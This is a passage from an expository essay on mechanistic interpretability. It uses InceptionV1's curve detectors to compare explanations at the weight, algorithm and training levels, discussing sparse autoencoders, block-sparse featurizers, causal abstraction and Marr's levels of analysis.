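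Finally, the researchers drew their own curves, which let them vary orientation and radius separately. Some simple drawings raised a detector's activation as much as 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Colour, brightness and whether the shape was filled in made little difference. Tight curves excited a detector over a wider range of orientations than shallow ones, as expected, because a tight arc turns through more directions. The researchers also drew angles, which excited a detector when one arm lay along its preferred curve, and more strongly when both arms roughly followed it. Rounding the corner increased the response further.

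Barely visible changes in the orientation or radius of a drawn curve could move a unit's response by several standard deviations. The label "curve detector" describes these units well on the whole, but someone who used it to predict an exact activation would often be wrong.

### How the weights build a curve

The other three arguments depend on the weights. In outline, Gabor filters combine into short line segments, which combine into longer lines and small curves, and these combine into the full curve detectors of the fifth layer. In the last step, which is the easiest to follow, a five-by-five grid of weights links each early curve detector in the fourth layer to each full curve detector in the fifth.

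When the early and later units prefer similar orientations, the large positive weights lie along an arc shaped like the curve that the later unit detects, with small negative or near-zero weights around it. A smaller curve excites the later unit wherever it touches the arc and runs the same way. When the two units prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative. If their orientations differ only slightly, the positive weights are often larger at the end of the arc that better fits the early unit's orientation.

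The inhibition helps to explain why the ten curve detectors in the fifth layer don't respond to their preferred curve turned upside down, while those in the fourth layer respond weakly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that early unit A responds to an upward curve with 1 and to a downward curve with 0.3, and that early unit B does the reverse. A later unit with a weight of 1 on A alone would respond to both curves. If it also has a weight of −1 on B, the upward curve gives 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and the downward curve gives 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, which the threshold turns into zero.

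The pattern of weights also turns with the orientation of the detector. Olah and colleagues call a circuit with this kind of symmetry equivariant. If θ is the orientation of the later unit, φ that of the earlier one and p a position in the grid, the weights follow approximately one rule:

w(θ, φ, p) ≈ f(R₋θ p, φ − θ)

R₋θ rotates the position back by θ. f depends only on where a point lies relative to the curve and on the difference between the two orientations. A reader who understands f for one detector therefore understands most of the other nine.

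Some details remain unexplained. The connection consists of two convolutions with a threshold between them, but the researchers ignored the threshold and multiplied the two sets of weights together. They also found many small weights whose role they don't know. The detectors respond slightly to short lines at right angles to the curve. This may be useful, since wheels have spokes and clocks have markings, or it may be a side effect of a convenient way to wire the circuit, in which case a theory of the problem would not predict it.

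The units that receive the curve detectors' output detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional curved surfaces. These connections show what this particular network uses its curve detectors for, which theories of natural images leave out. Bottom-up researchers therefore also study purpose, but they do so by examining the next layer.

Olah and colleagues argue that claims about circuits are easy to refute, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when the weights change. For example, Olah reports that when the team removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks from a later layer, the network misclassified animals that faced right. But a claim about a circuit, though precise, covers far less than a claim about the whole network.

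### Curve detectors written by hand

The strongest test was to rebuild the detectors from the explanation alone, an approach engineers call clean-room reimplementation. Olah wrote a small Python program that set the weights of an empty network without consulting the learned ones. The resulting network has five layers, hundreds of neurons and around 50,000 parameters, and it was never trained. Cammarata later extended it.

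*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) tests the hand-built units and those of InceptionV1 on the same synthetic curves. The hand-built units approximate the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations, but they are much less robust to changes in colour and texture. In InceptionV1, the units that detect shapes also draw on texture and colour units, with more of them at each layer, while the simplified version captures the geometry without them. The comparison also uses drawn curves, which are much easier than photographs.

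The experiment moves from Marr's implementation level to his algorithmic level. The researchers began with learned weights, which belong to the implementation, and extracted a set of representations (edges, lines, small curves and large curves) and a procedure for getting from one to the next. The procedure adds up smaller pieces that lie along the shape and subtracts pieces that run the opposite way. Olah then implemented it with different weights, and it still detected curves. The two networks share an algorithm, much as a cash register and a child with a pencil can share a method of addition.

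The rebuilt network shows that the procedure is enough to detect curves, but not that InceptionV1 uses it, because a different procedure might respond to the same drawings in the same way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's, layer by layer. The response plots support behavioural faithfulness, while the learned weights, where the researchers first found the arcs and the inhibition, support explanatory faithfulness.

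### A complete trace explains very little

Access to a network's weights is not enough to interpret it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that every network has what they call a straightforward explanation, which is a record of every calculation it performs on a given input. The record amounts to a formal proof that this input leads to this output. It is always available but rarely good, because it is neither short nor illuminating. For the toy edge filter and its image of 6 by 8 pixels, the record consists of 42 subtractions. "Marks vertical edges" is shorter, and it also lets a reader predict what the filter will do with the next image.

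This objection is decisive against stopping at the weights, but Olah's team went further and explained the curve detectors with a small program in place of tens of thousands of separate numbers. The program also predicts how the units respond to new curves. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that good explanations compress what they explain in a way that helps people understand it, and the program does this. However, it omits the small weights and the units' tolerance for colour and texture, which a trace would include.

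The objection narrows what the bottom-up view can claim. Weights are a good place to begin because they are exact and complete and do not depend on any theory of vision. But the successful explanation of curve detectors describes representations and steps, so it supports using weights as evidence more than it supports making them the target of interpretability.

### Finding a part and saying what it does

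Vilas and colleagues object that many studies claim to have found the mechanism behind a behaviour when they have only located a part of the network involved in it. Researchers switch off a neuron or replace its activity and see the output change, which shows that the neuron matters but not what it does.

The gap can mislead people in practice. Vilas and colleagues cite work on language models in which researchers located layers that carry factual information, but changing those layers did not reliably edit the facts as their location had suggested. Similarly, neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits were involved in processing speech, but they understood each circuit's role better only after proposing specific computational steps.

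Taken alone, the experiment with the right-facing head detector shows only that the network needs the unit, a result that many mechanisms would fit. The work on curve detectors goes further because it specifies which earlier units contribute, at which positions and with which sign, and how the sum becomes a response. So the objection applies to the weaker studies in the field but not to the programme's best example. It also gives a reasonable standard for new work, which is that someone else should be able to build the part from the description.

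### Theory in the choice of stimuli

Nobody studies a network without assumptions. Vilas and colleagues note that a bottom-up researcher must choose which parts to examine, how to disturb them, which responses to count and how to interpret the results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise reject the hope that data can be interpreted without theory, and add that people who think they hold no theory can easily hold a wrong one.

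In the curve experiments, the researchers drew curves because they already suspected that the units detected curves. They tested angles as the most likely alternative and admitted that they could not draw every possible shape. All four of Cammarata's labels described an image by its relation to a curve, so none could have revealed that the unit responded to, say, the rims of cups.

That possibility is realistic. Judged by drawn arcs alone, a unit in the sixth layer looks like a detector for upward curves, with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. The team also looked at photographs and found that the unit responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. This let them correct the label, although deciding when to call a curve a cup still takes judgment.

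The best reply to the objection is that the methods make different assumptions. A researcher who uses drawings must choose a shape in advance, which feature visualisation doesn't require, and photographs cover whatever is in the data set. If all three methods indicate that a neuron detects curves, a single bad assumption is unlikely to explain the agreement. "Without a priori theories" is therefore an exaggeration, but a researcher can start with weaker assumptions than a full theory of the task and test them along the way.

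Nearly all of these methods assume that the neuron is the right part to examine, which makes that assumption harder to test with them. Vilas and colleagues compare bottom-up interpretability to the effort to map all the brain's connections, which critics say delivered far less than promised. One reason they give is that the brain's parts rarely match its functions one to one. Artificial networks are easier to study than brains, since researchers can read and change every weight and test as many images as they like, but they have the same mismatch. For example, one unit in a later layer of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

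Polysemantic neurons make weights ambiguous. If two connected neurons each respond to five unrelated things, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections that can't be read separately. Olah and colleagues also traced a case in which the network seems to create this problem. One layer has a neuron that detects cars, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They suggest that this saves neurons and works as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. The curve detectors were an unusually favourable case, because each of the ten could be read almost on its own.

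## The case for targeting representations and algorithms

A network can follow a simple procedure even if few of its neurons have a simple meaning. It might store "curve bulging upwards" as a pattern across twenty neurons, and nobody would find that pattern by reading the neurons one at a time. Knowing the network's task wouldn't reveal the pattern either, just as we can't tell whether a device takes first or second derivatives if we know only that it finds edges. Supporters of the algorithmic level conclude that interpretability should look for the representations a network uses and the steps that transform them, wherever in the network they lie.

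Love (2015), in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*, defends the same position for the study of people. Theories at the computational level often assume that people behave optimally. Love complains that when such a theory fails, the theorist can revise the assumed goal or surroundings until the optimal answer matches what people do. Love also points out that even a recording of every neuron at every moment would not by itself show anyone how to teach a class or treat depression. Researchers would still need an account of the mental process before they could look for it in the recording.

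Researchers can read every weight and activation in an artificial network. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) place the useful explanations at a level between the weights and the input-output function, which they identify with Marr's algorithmic level.

Critics have long complained that algorithmic theories are arbitrary, because countless programs can produce the same behaviour. Love responds that the theories should also be tested against evidence from inside the system. Psychologists had argued for decades over whether people sort new objects by comparing them with remembered examples or with an average member of each category. In one classic task, both kinds of model fitted people's choices very well. Love and two colleagues then compared the models' internal states with brain scans, and the model based on remembered examples matched the scans better. Love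 concedes that linking algorithms to the brain this closely blurs Marr's distinctions, and he wonders whether the levels are still useful. His argument supports starting with the algorithm and using evidence from the other levels to study it.

### More features than neurons

Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, is the main reason to doubt that neurons are the right parts to target. A network of two neurons is enough to show how superposition could work.

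Two neurons can represent three features if the features use the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, a later unit multiplies the current activity by the feature's pattern, entry by entry, and adds the products. When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the activity is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A threshold at zero removes the two false readings. But when only the second and third features are present, each at strength 1, the activity is (−1, 0), and each of them reads as 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works well only if features seldom occur together. The first neuron's activity changes with all three features, so it doesn't reveal on its own which feature is present.

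A network that uses superposition can still follow a clear procedure. A researcher who knew the three patterns could read all three features from these two neurons most of the time, but finding the patterns is difficult in a network that nobody designed.

### Curves as single directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to learn the patterns from recorded activations. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, writes one common version as follows:

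z = TopK(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

x lists the activations of a layer's neurons at one position in an image. The encoder, W_enc, computes a score for every direction in a large dictionary. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder, W_dec, adds up those k directions, each multiplied by its score. The two b terms are constant offsets. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and the b terms to bring x̂ as close to x as possible. Bozoukov kept 32 directions at a time from a dictionary 16 times the size of the input.

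Gorton penalized the total activity instead of fixing the count, as in the sparse coding of images. Both versions assume that a feature is a single direction, so it can vary only in strength.

Gorton trained a dictionary on the fifth layer of InceptionV1, which contains the ten well-studied curve detectors, and gave it eight times as many features as the layer has neurons. The training data were activations from ImageNet photographs. She took ten positions from each image and favoured those with strong activity, since most positions show only background. She tested the features with drawn curves and found that some closely matched the known neurons, while others filled gaps between them.

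Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves at two very different orientations, a natural candidate for superposition. The SAE broke it down mainly into three features: one for each curve, and one that still responded to both. She suspected that the third was a failure of the method, so she trained two more SAEs with stronger penalties. The double feature's peak activity fell, while the two separate curve features peaked higher. This fits the hypothesis that the neuron combines two features. It also shows that the list of features depends on a setting the researcher chooses. SAEs trained from different random starting points can also produce different features.

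Gorton calls the work "a very early report" and offers examples instead of a systematic count. InceptionV1's fifth layer applies filters of several sizes in parallel branches, and the main experiments covered only the branch with 5-by-5 filters, where curve detectors are concentrated. When Gorton later trained an SAE on the whole layer, even the feature most concentrated in that branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there. So the curve features she first found are probably incomplete versions of patterns that extend across the layer.

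### One block for every orientation

Orientation varies continuously, so there is no natural count of curve features. Suppose that the activity for curves of every orientation lies on a circle in a plane, and that an SAE may use only one direction per curve. With ten evenly spaced directions, a curve can lie up to 18 degrees from the nearest one, and the reconstruction then misses sin² 18°, or about 9.5%, of the squared length of the activity vector. With twenty directions, the maximum error is about 2.4%. A larger dictionary can therefore lower the error by dividing the circle more finely, and the number of curve features it contains will depend on the size of the dictionary as well as on the network.

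Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that both the curve neurons and Gorton's features are slices of this kind. The team comes from Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, and several universities. Their alternative is the block-sparse featurizer (BSF), which replaces single directions with small groups of directions, called blocks. It treats a layer's activity as a sum:

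x = Σ m_g + ε,  where m_g = z_g D_g

The sum runs over the few features present in the input, and m_g is the contribution of feature g. D_g is a block of b perpendicular directions, z_g lists the b coordinates of the contribution within the block, and ε is noise. The variant that Fel and colleagues used for curves computes the coordinates directly from the activity:

z_g = γ x D_gᵀ

Here γ is a single learned scale. The method keeps only the k blocks whose coordinates have the greatest length, ‖z_g‖. That length measures how strongly a feature is present, as a score does in an SAE, while the position inside the block shows which variety of the feature it is. An ideal block for orientation with b = 2 would have coordinates (cos θ, sin θ), whose length is 1 at every orientation and whose angle is the orientation. With b = 1, a block is a single direction and the method reduces to a form of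 SAE.

A BSF assumes that the contributions of features add up, that only a few features are present at once, and that each feature lies in a low-dimensional subspace. Fel and colleagues treat these assumptions as a hypothesis about vision models and expect them to fit language and video poorly.

For InceptionV1 they allowed each block 16 dimensions, far more than a circle needs. A single block stayed active for drawn curves of every orientation. As the drawn curve turned through 360 degrees, the block's contribution traced a closed path, which they broke down into Fourier harmonics:

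m(θ) = m₀ + Σ_ω (a_ω cos ωθ + c_ω sin ωθ)

Each a_ω and c_ω is a vector, and harmonic ω completes its loop ω times while the curve rotates once. The first harmonic accounts for 59% of the variance along the path and differs between a curve and the same curve rotated by 180 degrees. The second accounts for 18% and has the same value in both orientations. The third accounts for 12% and repeats every 120 degrees. The fourth still accounts for 7%, so the share does not drop sharply after the third.

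Fourier analysis can find harmonics in almost any signal, so Fel and colleagues ran a null baseline. They kept the first harmonic of the network's response, replaced everything else with random noise of equal energy, and passed the result through the same block. The second and third harmonics then carried only 0.04% each, so noise doesn't explain the original result.

There is, however, a more ordinary explanation for the higher harmonics. Suppose that every curve unit has the same bell-shaped response f, centred on its own preferred orientation θᵢ, so that its activity is f(θ − θᵢ). Shifting f along the orientation axis changes where its harmonics peak but not how large they are. The population therefore has harmonics in the same proportions as f, and any response that isn't a pure cosine wave has harmonics above the first. The bell-shaped responses that researchers measured in 2020 thus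 already imply higher harmonics. The block usefully gathers these responses into one object, but the presence of harmonics doesn't show that InceptionV1 computes with them.

Fel and colleagues built synthetic data from 128 known features to test whether methods could recover them. Half were single directions and half were curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices, and each data point was the sum of four features. They matched each feature to the block that best predicted its presence, then measured how much of the feature's variance that block could reconstruct. Three variants of the BSF scored between 0.93 and 0.97. An SAE scored about 0.53, even though it could use as many directions as each feature needed. The ceiling, calculated from the true subspaces, was 0.99.

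The gap is large, but the data had exactly the structure that a BSF assumes, with no added noise. The test shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but it doesn't show whether they hold in InceptionV1. The paper is also a preprint by the method's developers, so other groups still need to check its results.

### Choosing a description by its length

Accuracy alone can't settle whether directions or blocks describe a layer better, because accuracy improves whenever the researcher adds more directions, activates more of them or enlarges the blocks. Description length charges for these additions. It is the number of bits needed to transmit the activations to an agreed accuracy, using a given dictionary:

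L(x) = log₂ C(G, k) + L(z) + L(r) + L(D)/N

The first term is the description length needed to specify which k of the G blocks are active, where C(G, k) is the number of possible choices. L(z) is the description length of the coordinates within those blocks, and L(r) is that of the remainder the blocks don't capture. L(D) is the description length of the dictionary, which is divided among the N activations encoded with it.

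Naming one of eight equally likely items takes 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose 8 blocks from 1,000, so naming the active ones takes about 64 bits. If each block contains four directions, the dictionary holds 4,000 directions, of which 32 are active. Naming those 32 individually takes about 265 bits. Both codes must also include 32 coordinates, but the block code saves about 200 bits because it doesn't need to describe combinations that use only part of a block.

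There is a saving only if the SAE needs all 32 directions. If it uses one rough direction for each of the eight features, specifying 8 directions out of 4,000 takes about 80 bits, and the code includes 8 coordinates instead of 32. But the remainder is larger and takes more bits to encode, so which code is shorter depends on the data.

Fel and colleagues measured the total code length on DINOv3, a recent general-purpose vision model, rather than on the curves of InceptionV1. They allowed an error of 20% of the variance because DINOv3 still classified images almost as well with errors up to that size. For the variant they had used on the curves, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest codes, which were also shorter than an SAE's. These comparisons varied the size of the blocks but kept the total number of blocks and the number active fixed. Naming the active blocks therefore took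 the same number of bits throughout, and the codes were shorter because the remainder was smaller. For another variant, single directions were sometimes the best or close to it. Fel and colleagues warn that the differences near the minimum are slight and that only the general trend is reliable.

Description length gives a principled reason to prefer one dictionary to another, and it fits the idea that good explanations compress. But a short code that lets a computer rebuild the activations scores well even if people cannot understand it or the network does not use its parts.

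### Swapping one variable of an algorithm

To test whether a simple algorithm describes a network, causal abstraction intervenes on both and compares the effects. Its basic tool is the interchange intervention. Researchers run the network on one input, the base, but replace part of its internal activity with the activity the same part had on another input, the source. They make the matching replacement in the algorithm and check whether the two outputs still agree.

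Suppose a small network receives a drawing of two curves, each bulging up or down, and reports whether they bulge the same way. A proposed algorithm finds the direction of the left curve, P, then the direction of the right curve, Q, and answers "same" if P equals Q. Both curves bulge up in one input, the base, and down in another, the source, so the right answer is "same" for each. Researchers copy only the activity that supposedly represents P from the source run into the base run. In the algorithm, this changes P to "down" and leaves Q as "up", so the answer becomes "different". If the network implements the algorithm, its answer should change too. If the copied activity actually represented the verdict "same", the network's answer would not change, and the proposed match would fail.

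The test also works when no single neuron represents P. Let up be 1 and down be −1, and let two neurons mix the directions:

h₁ = 0.6P + 0.8Q,  h₂ = −0.8P + 0.6Q

The researchers can recover the two variables by reversing the mixture, which gives P = 0.6h₁ − 0.8h₂ and Q = 0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂. Suppose the network answers "different" whenever |P − Q|, which equals |0.2h₁ + 1.4h₂|, is greater than 1. The base produces the activity (1.4, −0.2) and the source produces (−1.4, 0.2). Both give zero, so the network answers "same" for each. Replacing only the base's P with the source's changes the base activity to (0.2, 1.4). |P − Q| is now 2, so the network answers "different", as the algorithm predicts. Copying either single neuron from the source instead gives 0.56, and the answer remains "same". An experiment restricted to single neurons would therefore miss a variable that the network uses. Geiger and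 colleagues call replacing a variable like P, which is spread across neurons, a distributed interchange intervention.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, express the general requirement in one line:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. The map ω translates i into an intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's resulting state into the algorithm's variables. Intervening on the network and then translating its state must give the same result as running the algorithm under the translated intervention. Loose rules for the translation may allow too many claims about what a system represents, and theorists have proved that this test becomes trivial if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated.

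Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. In the toy, any of the four possible images can be the base and any can be the source, so there are 16 swaps of P. If the outputs matched on 15 of them, the accuracy would be 94%.

Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of shapes were alike, meaning that the shapes matched within both pairs or within neither. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. Reading the network's weights did not show whether it worked this way. A training procedure called distributed alignment search then found a rotation of a hidden layer, a change of axes like the one in the toy, under which the algorithm described the network. This supports the algorithmic level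 more directly than the curve results do, because the researchers found steps that reading the weights had failed to reveal. But they had to propose the algorithm first, and nobody has one to propose for most of what a large network does.

### What later layers read

A compact code for a layer's activity need not be the code that later layers use. An SAE or BSF is trained to reconstruct one layer's activations, and its training doesn't take into account what the network does with them afterwards. The part it leaves out may therefore have a large effect on later layers. If a later unit's weights on this remainder are ten times as large as its weights on a block, a remainder one tenth the size of the block's contribution to the activations can affect the unit just as much.

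Fel and colleagues describe most of their analysis as "purely statistical". They tested the effect of changing a block only in SDXL, an image generator. Setting a block that was active for pretzels to various values during generation produced different pretzel images, and similar experiments altered pictures of hats, men and coffee. These examples show that changing a block can change a network's output in recognisable ways, but they don't show that InceptionV1 uses its curve block.

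The objection is a good reason not to accept the curve block as part of InceptionV1's algorithm yet. It doesn't count against looking for algorithms, because a description of the steps is wrong if later steps ignore the variables it names. Researchers can test directly whether that happens in InceptionV1.

Researchers could begin with the weights. Before applying its threshold, a unit in the next layer computes a sum that splits exactly into contributions from the curve block, other blocks and the remainder. If the unit's weights are perpendicular to the plane of the third harmonic, for example, that harmonic contributes nothing to the sum.

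Interchange interventions would then show how the rest of the network responds. Researchers could take two drawings that differ only in the orientation of one curve and copy the curve block's contribution from one to the other, leaving all other activity unchanged. The circle and spiral detectors that take input from the curve units should respond as if that curve had turned. Researchers could also move the block's activity along its loop to an orientation between those that neighboring curve neurons prefer. If later layers treat orientation as continuous, they should respond as they would to a real curve at that angle. Moving the activity to a point halfway across the loop should not have this effect, because no curve corresponds to that point. Removing one harmonic at a time would show which ones the later units depend on.

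Each test needs controls, such as the same change made in a random 16-dimensional subspace with equal variance. The most informative control would swap the activity of the ten curve neurons, or of Gorton's features, instead of the block. Separate detectors can clearly perform much of the computation, since the hand-built network in *Curve Circuits* relied on them. If swapping the block predicts the behaviour of later layers better than swapping the neurons, the block is the better candidate for the variable the network uses. If both predict it equally well, the block is only a shorter description of the same algorithm.

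## Combining the levels, or describing training instead

The case for each level has so far relied on evidence from the others. Olah and colleagues inferred a procedure from weights, and testing a proposed algorithm by causal abstraction requires access to the activations. Some researchers conclude that an adequate explanation must cover every level and use each to check the rest. Others think a trained network has no description short enough for anyone to understand, and would rather explain the training that produced it.

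### Constraints in both directions

Vilas and colleagues want interpretability to describe networks at all levels. Like Marr and Poggio's 1976 memo, their scheme has four, with a level of basic operations between the algorithm and its implementation. Their example is how language models recall facts. At the computational level, a fact is a triple such as (France, capital, Paris), and the task is to fill in the missing third entry. A candidate algorithm scores words by their association with the subject, with the relation and with the two together, then adds up the scores and picks the word with the highest total. Suppose, ignoring the joint scores, that "France" gives 2 points each to "Paris" and "wine", and "capital" gives 1 point each to "Paris" and "Rome". "Paris" has the highest total, 3. The basic operation uses a pair of stored patterns. When the input matches one, the network adds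 the other to its output. Several kinds of layer in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can implement this operation.

Researchers use the definition of the task to decide what information to look for inside the network, and the network's architecture limits which tasks they can sensibly attribute to it. Theorists can prove that a given type of network cannot solve certain problems. If they have proved this of transformers for some problem, it is wrong to say that a transformer solves it, even if that description fits the transformer's behaviour on a set of tests.

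A theory of the steps a system carries out can also guide the choice of which parts to study. Scientists had long supposed that people recognise speech partly by cutting sound into segments. When they looked for this operation in the brain, they found it more useful to study rhythmic activity in large groups of neurons than to study the connections between cells.

Curve detection shows the constraints working in both directions. Along a curve, the orientation of the edge changes steadily with position. This definition excludes some algorithms, such as one that only counts the edges of each orientation, which would give the same answer if someone cut an arc into short pieces and scattered them. So a researcher should look for connections in which the orientation of the earlier unit depends on its place in the grid, and InceptionV1 has them.

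The wiring rules out other algorithms. A first-layer kernel spans 7 pixels, while the curves that the fifth-layer units detect have a radius of about 60. Over a short stretch of length s, a curve of radius r turns through s/r radians and bows away from a straight line by about s²/8r. With s = 7 and r = 60, the curve turns by less than 7 degrees and bows by a tenth of a pixel. A first-layer unit responds to this almost as it would to a straight edge, so the network has to compare edges at several positions to detect the curvature. The network also can't trace a line of any length from end to end, because signals pass through a fixed number of layers once. Adding up pieces at set positions along an arc does the task within these limits.

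Few researchers would object to this advice, but it gives them little help with choosing a target, because it recommends pursuing every description and offers no rule for which to trust when two conflict. Researchers who keep adjusting the description at each level to fit the others may also end up with descriptions that agree but are wrong. To guard against this, Vilas and colleagues propose severe tests, which are experiments that a wrong proposal would probably fail. They recommend comparing a trained network with an untrained one, and trying out methods on systems whose design the researchers already know. The hand-built curve network would suit the second purpose well, since someone could train a sparse autoencoder or a block-sparse featurizer on it and check whether the method finds the lines and small curves that Olah put there.

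### Which methods belong to which level

*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He et al., 2024) also argues for constraints in both directions, and it sorts the methods of neuroscience and AI by Marr's levels. This sorting is not straightforward. The table gives the assignments in two related frameworks but omits Vilas and colleagues' level of basic operations.

| Level | Ku and colleagues | Vilas and colleagues |
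|---|---|---|
| Computational | Reasoning from the training objective; comparison with ideal solutions | Formal definitions of a capacity; proofs of what an architecture can compute; purpose-made test sets |
| Algorithmic | Systematic errors; similarity judgments; hidden associations between words | Step-by-step procedures; causal models |
| Implementation | Swapping activations between runs; circuits; sparse autoencoders; geometry of representations | Automated searches for circuits and features |

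Ku and colleagues' methods for the algorithmic level treat the model like a participant in a psychology experiment. In one study, researchers asked language models how similar pairs of musical notes were. The ratings fell as the notes moved apart in pitch but rose again at the octave. When the researchers arranged the notes in space so that similar ones lay close together, the notes formed a helix, as they do with people's ratings. In another study, models that handle both images and text easily found a target with one distinctive feature. When only a combination of features set the target apart, the models did worse as the number of distractors grew. Ku and colleagues take this as a sign that the models process several items at once and that shared features interfere.

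Neither study required access to the network's activations. Ku and colleagues assign most work on the network's internals, including sparse autoencoders and the geometry of representations, to the implementation level, but He and colleagues assign both of these to the algorithmic level.

The disagreement matters less if one classifies the claims instead of the tools. Gorton's sparse autoencoders support a claim about the algorithm, that InceptionV1 represents curves at orientations between those of the known neurons. They also support a claim about the implementation, that one feature's weight lies mostly in a single branch of the layer.

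He et al. also complain that interpretability has underexplored the computational level. Vilas et al. agree that the field needs more formal definitions of what networks can do. They warn against inferring a capacity directly from behaviour, since a classifier that separates animals from objects may have learned something general about animals or may be relying on the background. The complaint is weak for edge filters, which have had theories of their purpose since Marr's day. It fits curve detectors better, because Olah et al. explain in detail how the network builds them but have no theory that would have predicted a radius of 60 pixels.

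### Where algorithm and implementation run together

Ku and colleagues note that neural networks blur the line between the algorithmic and implementation levels, and He and colleagues also find the division weaker in artificial networks. The toy edge filter shows why, since its algorithm ("subtract each pixel from its left-hand neighbour") is almost the same statement as its implementation ("use the weights 1 and −1").

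One could go further and call any network an algorithm as it stands, a possibility that *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) considers. The sequence of weight matrices would be the algorithm, and a computer would merely execute it. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, call such an application of Marr's levels trivial. It labels the activations as the representations and running the network as the algorithm, but leaves out what interpretability researchers want to know about either.

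*Mathematical Informatics* separates programs that have a much shorter description from programs that don't, without changing the definition of an algorithm. It treats a short description as a strong form of explainability. By this standard the curve detectors have an algorithm distinct from their weights, since a small program can generate weights that do roughly the same job. If part of a network has no description shorter than its weights, a description of its algorithm would differ little from a description of its weights. Whether Marr's distinction is useful for a network therefore depends partly on how far its weights can be compressed.

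### Explaining the recipe

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, doubt that trained networks can be compressed far enough for people to understand them. A programmer can define an object-recognition network and its training in fewer than 100 lines of code, which students can understand. Training then produces millions of weights that nobody understands in the same way. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that researchers should concentrate on the architecture, the objective and the learning rule.

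Lillicrap and Kording base their argument on a contrast between tic-tac-toe and Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a comparable list for Go. Books of advice help, but any small set of rules leaves out a lot of information about how to play better. Lillicrap and Kording think recognising objects is like Go, because much of what a person knows about the world doesn't follow from general principles. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. In 2019 engineers could not readily compress an ImageNet classifier below about 100,000 free parameters, and even the compressed versions were not meaningful to people.

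Lillicrap and Kording also reject the hope that a brain can be summarised the way physics summarises a gas. Temperature and pressure describe a gas well, even though nobody can list the state of every atom, because the atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past. Each cell in a brain, however, may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. A trained network's units also differ from one another, though many in the early layers fall into families.

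The proposal was first made about brains. In *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016), Marblestone, Wayne and Kording suggested that the brain optimises cost functions, and that these vary between regions and over development. *A deep learning framework for neuroscience* (2019), by Richards, Lillicrap and colleagues, makes a related case for studying objectives, learning rules and architectures.

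Describing training is an attractive way to explain early vision. Several classifiers with different architectures developed the same kinds of curve detector, which suggests that the cause is something their training setups share. Sparse coding is a productive example of this approach, deriving edge filters from photographs and a simple objective. But listing the parts of a training setup only begins to explain the curve detectors. Researchers would also need to find out which part matters, for instance by retraining the same architecture on images that contain only straight lines.

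### Can the learned parts be written down?

Lillicrap and Kording say they would change their minds if there were an "intermediate language" in which a programmer could write a powerful image classifier without any training. Olah's hand-built curve detectors meet this condition for one family of units, and fixed Gabor filters come close for much of a network's first layer. The claim that learned properties have no short description is therefore too strong for early vision.

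They have a good answer, though. They accept that people can build good models where the world is simple, such as models of the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head moves. Detecting edges and curves may be simple in the same way. The hand-built detectors are also less robust than the learned ones, and nobody has shown that they could replace them in a working classifier. The eight fixed filter shapes in ConvNeXt reached nearly full accuracy only after the rest of the network had trained around them. These examples show only that people can write down parts of a network, which is much less than writing down the whole.

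Lindsay, in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), suspects that more compact descriptions of the whole network exist. She cites networks that work as well with a fraction of their weights, and a study that predicted as many as 95% of a model's weights from the other 5%. This is evidence that networks are redundant more than that they are intelligible, since 5% of a network with ten million weights is still half a million numbers.

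Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a more general reason for optimism. A network that handles new examples must have learned some of the structure in its training data, and they define structure as whatever makes a shorter description possible. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes grokking, in which a network seems for a long time only to memorise its training examples and then abruptly begins to answer new ones correctly. Measures of the network's complexity typically fall at the same time. This counts against the idea that training fills a network with incompressible detail, but it doesn't show that the shorter description is short enough for a person to follow. Knowledge about balloons, for example, helps a network with new photographs of balloons without reducing to a rule.

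The training recipe is long too because, as Lindsay points out, the data set is not compact. InceptionV1's recipe looks short because it uses the name "ImageNet" in place of more than a million labelled photographs. If a name can stand in for the data, "the weights of InceptionV1" is a short description too. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge that nobody can take in the data as a whole, but they defend the recipe as useful. Someone who has it can change the architecture or the task and train again, which the finished weights alone don't allow.

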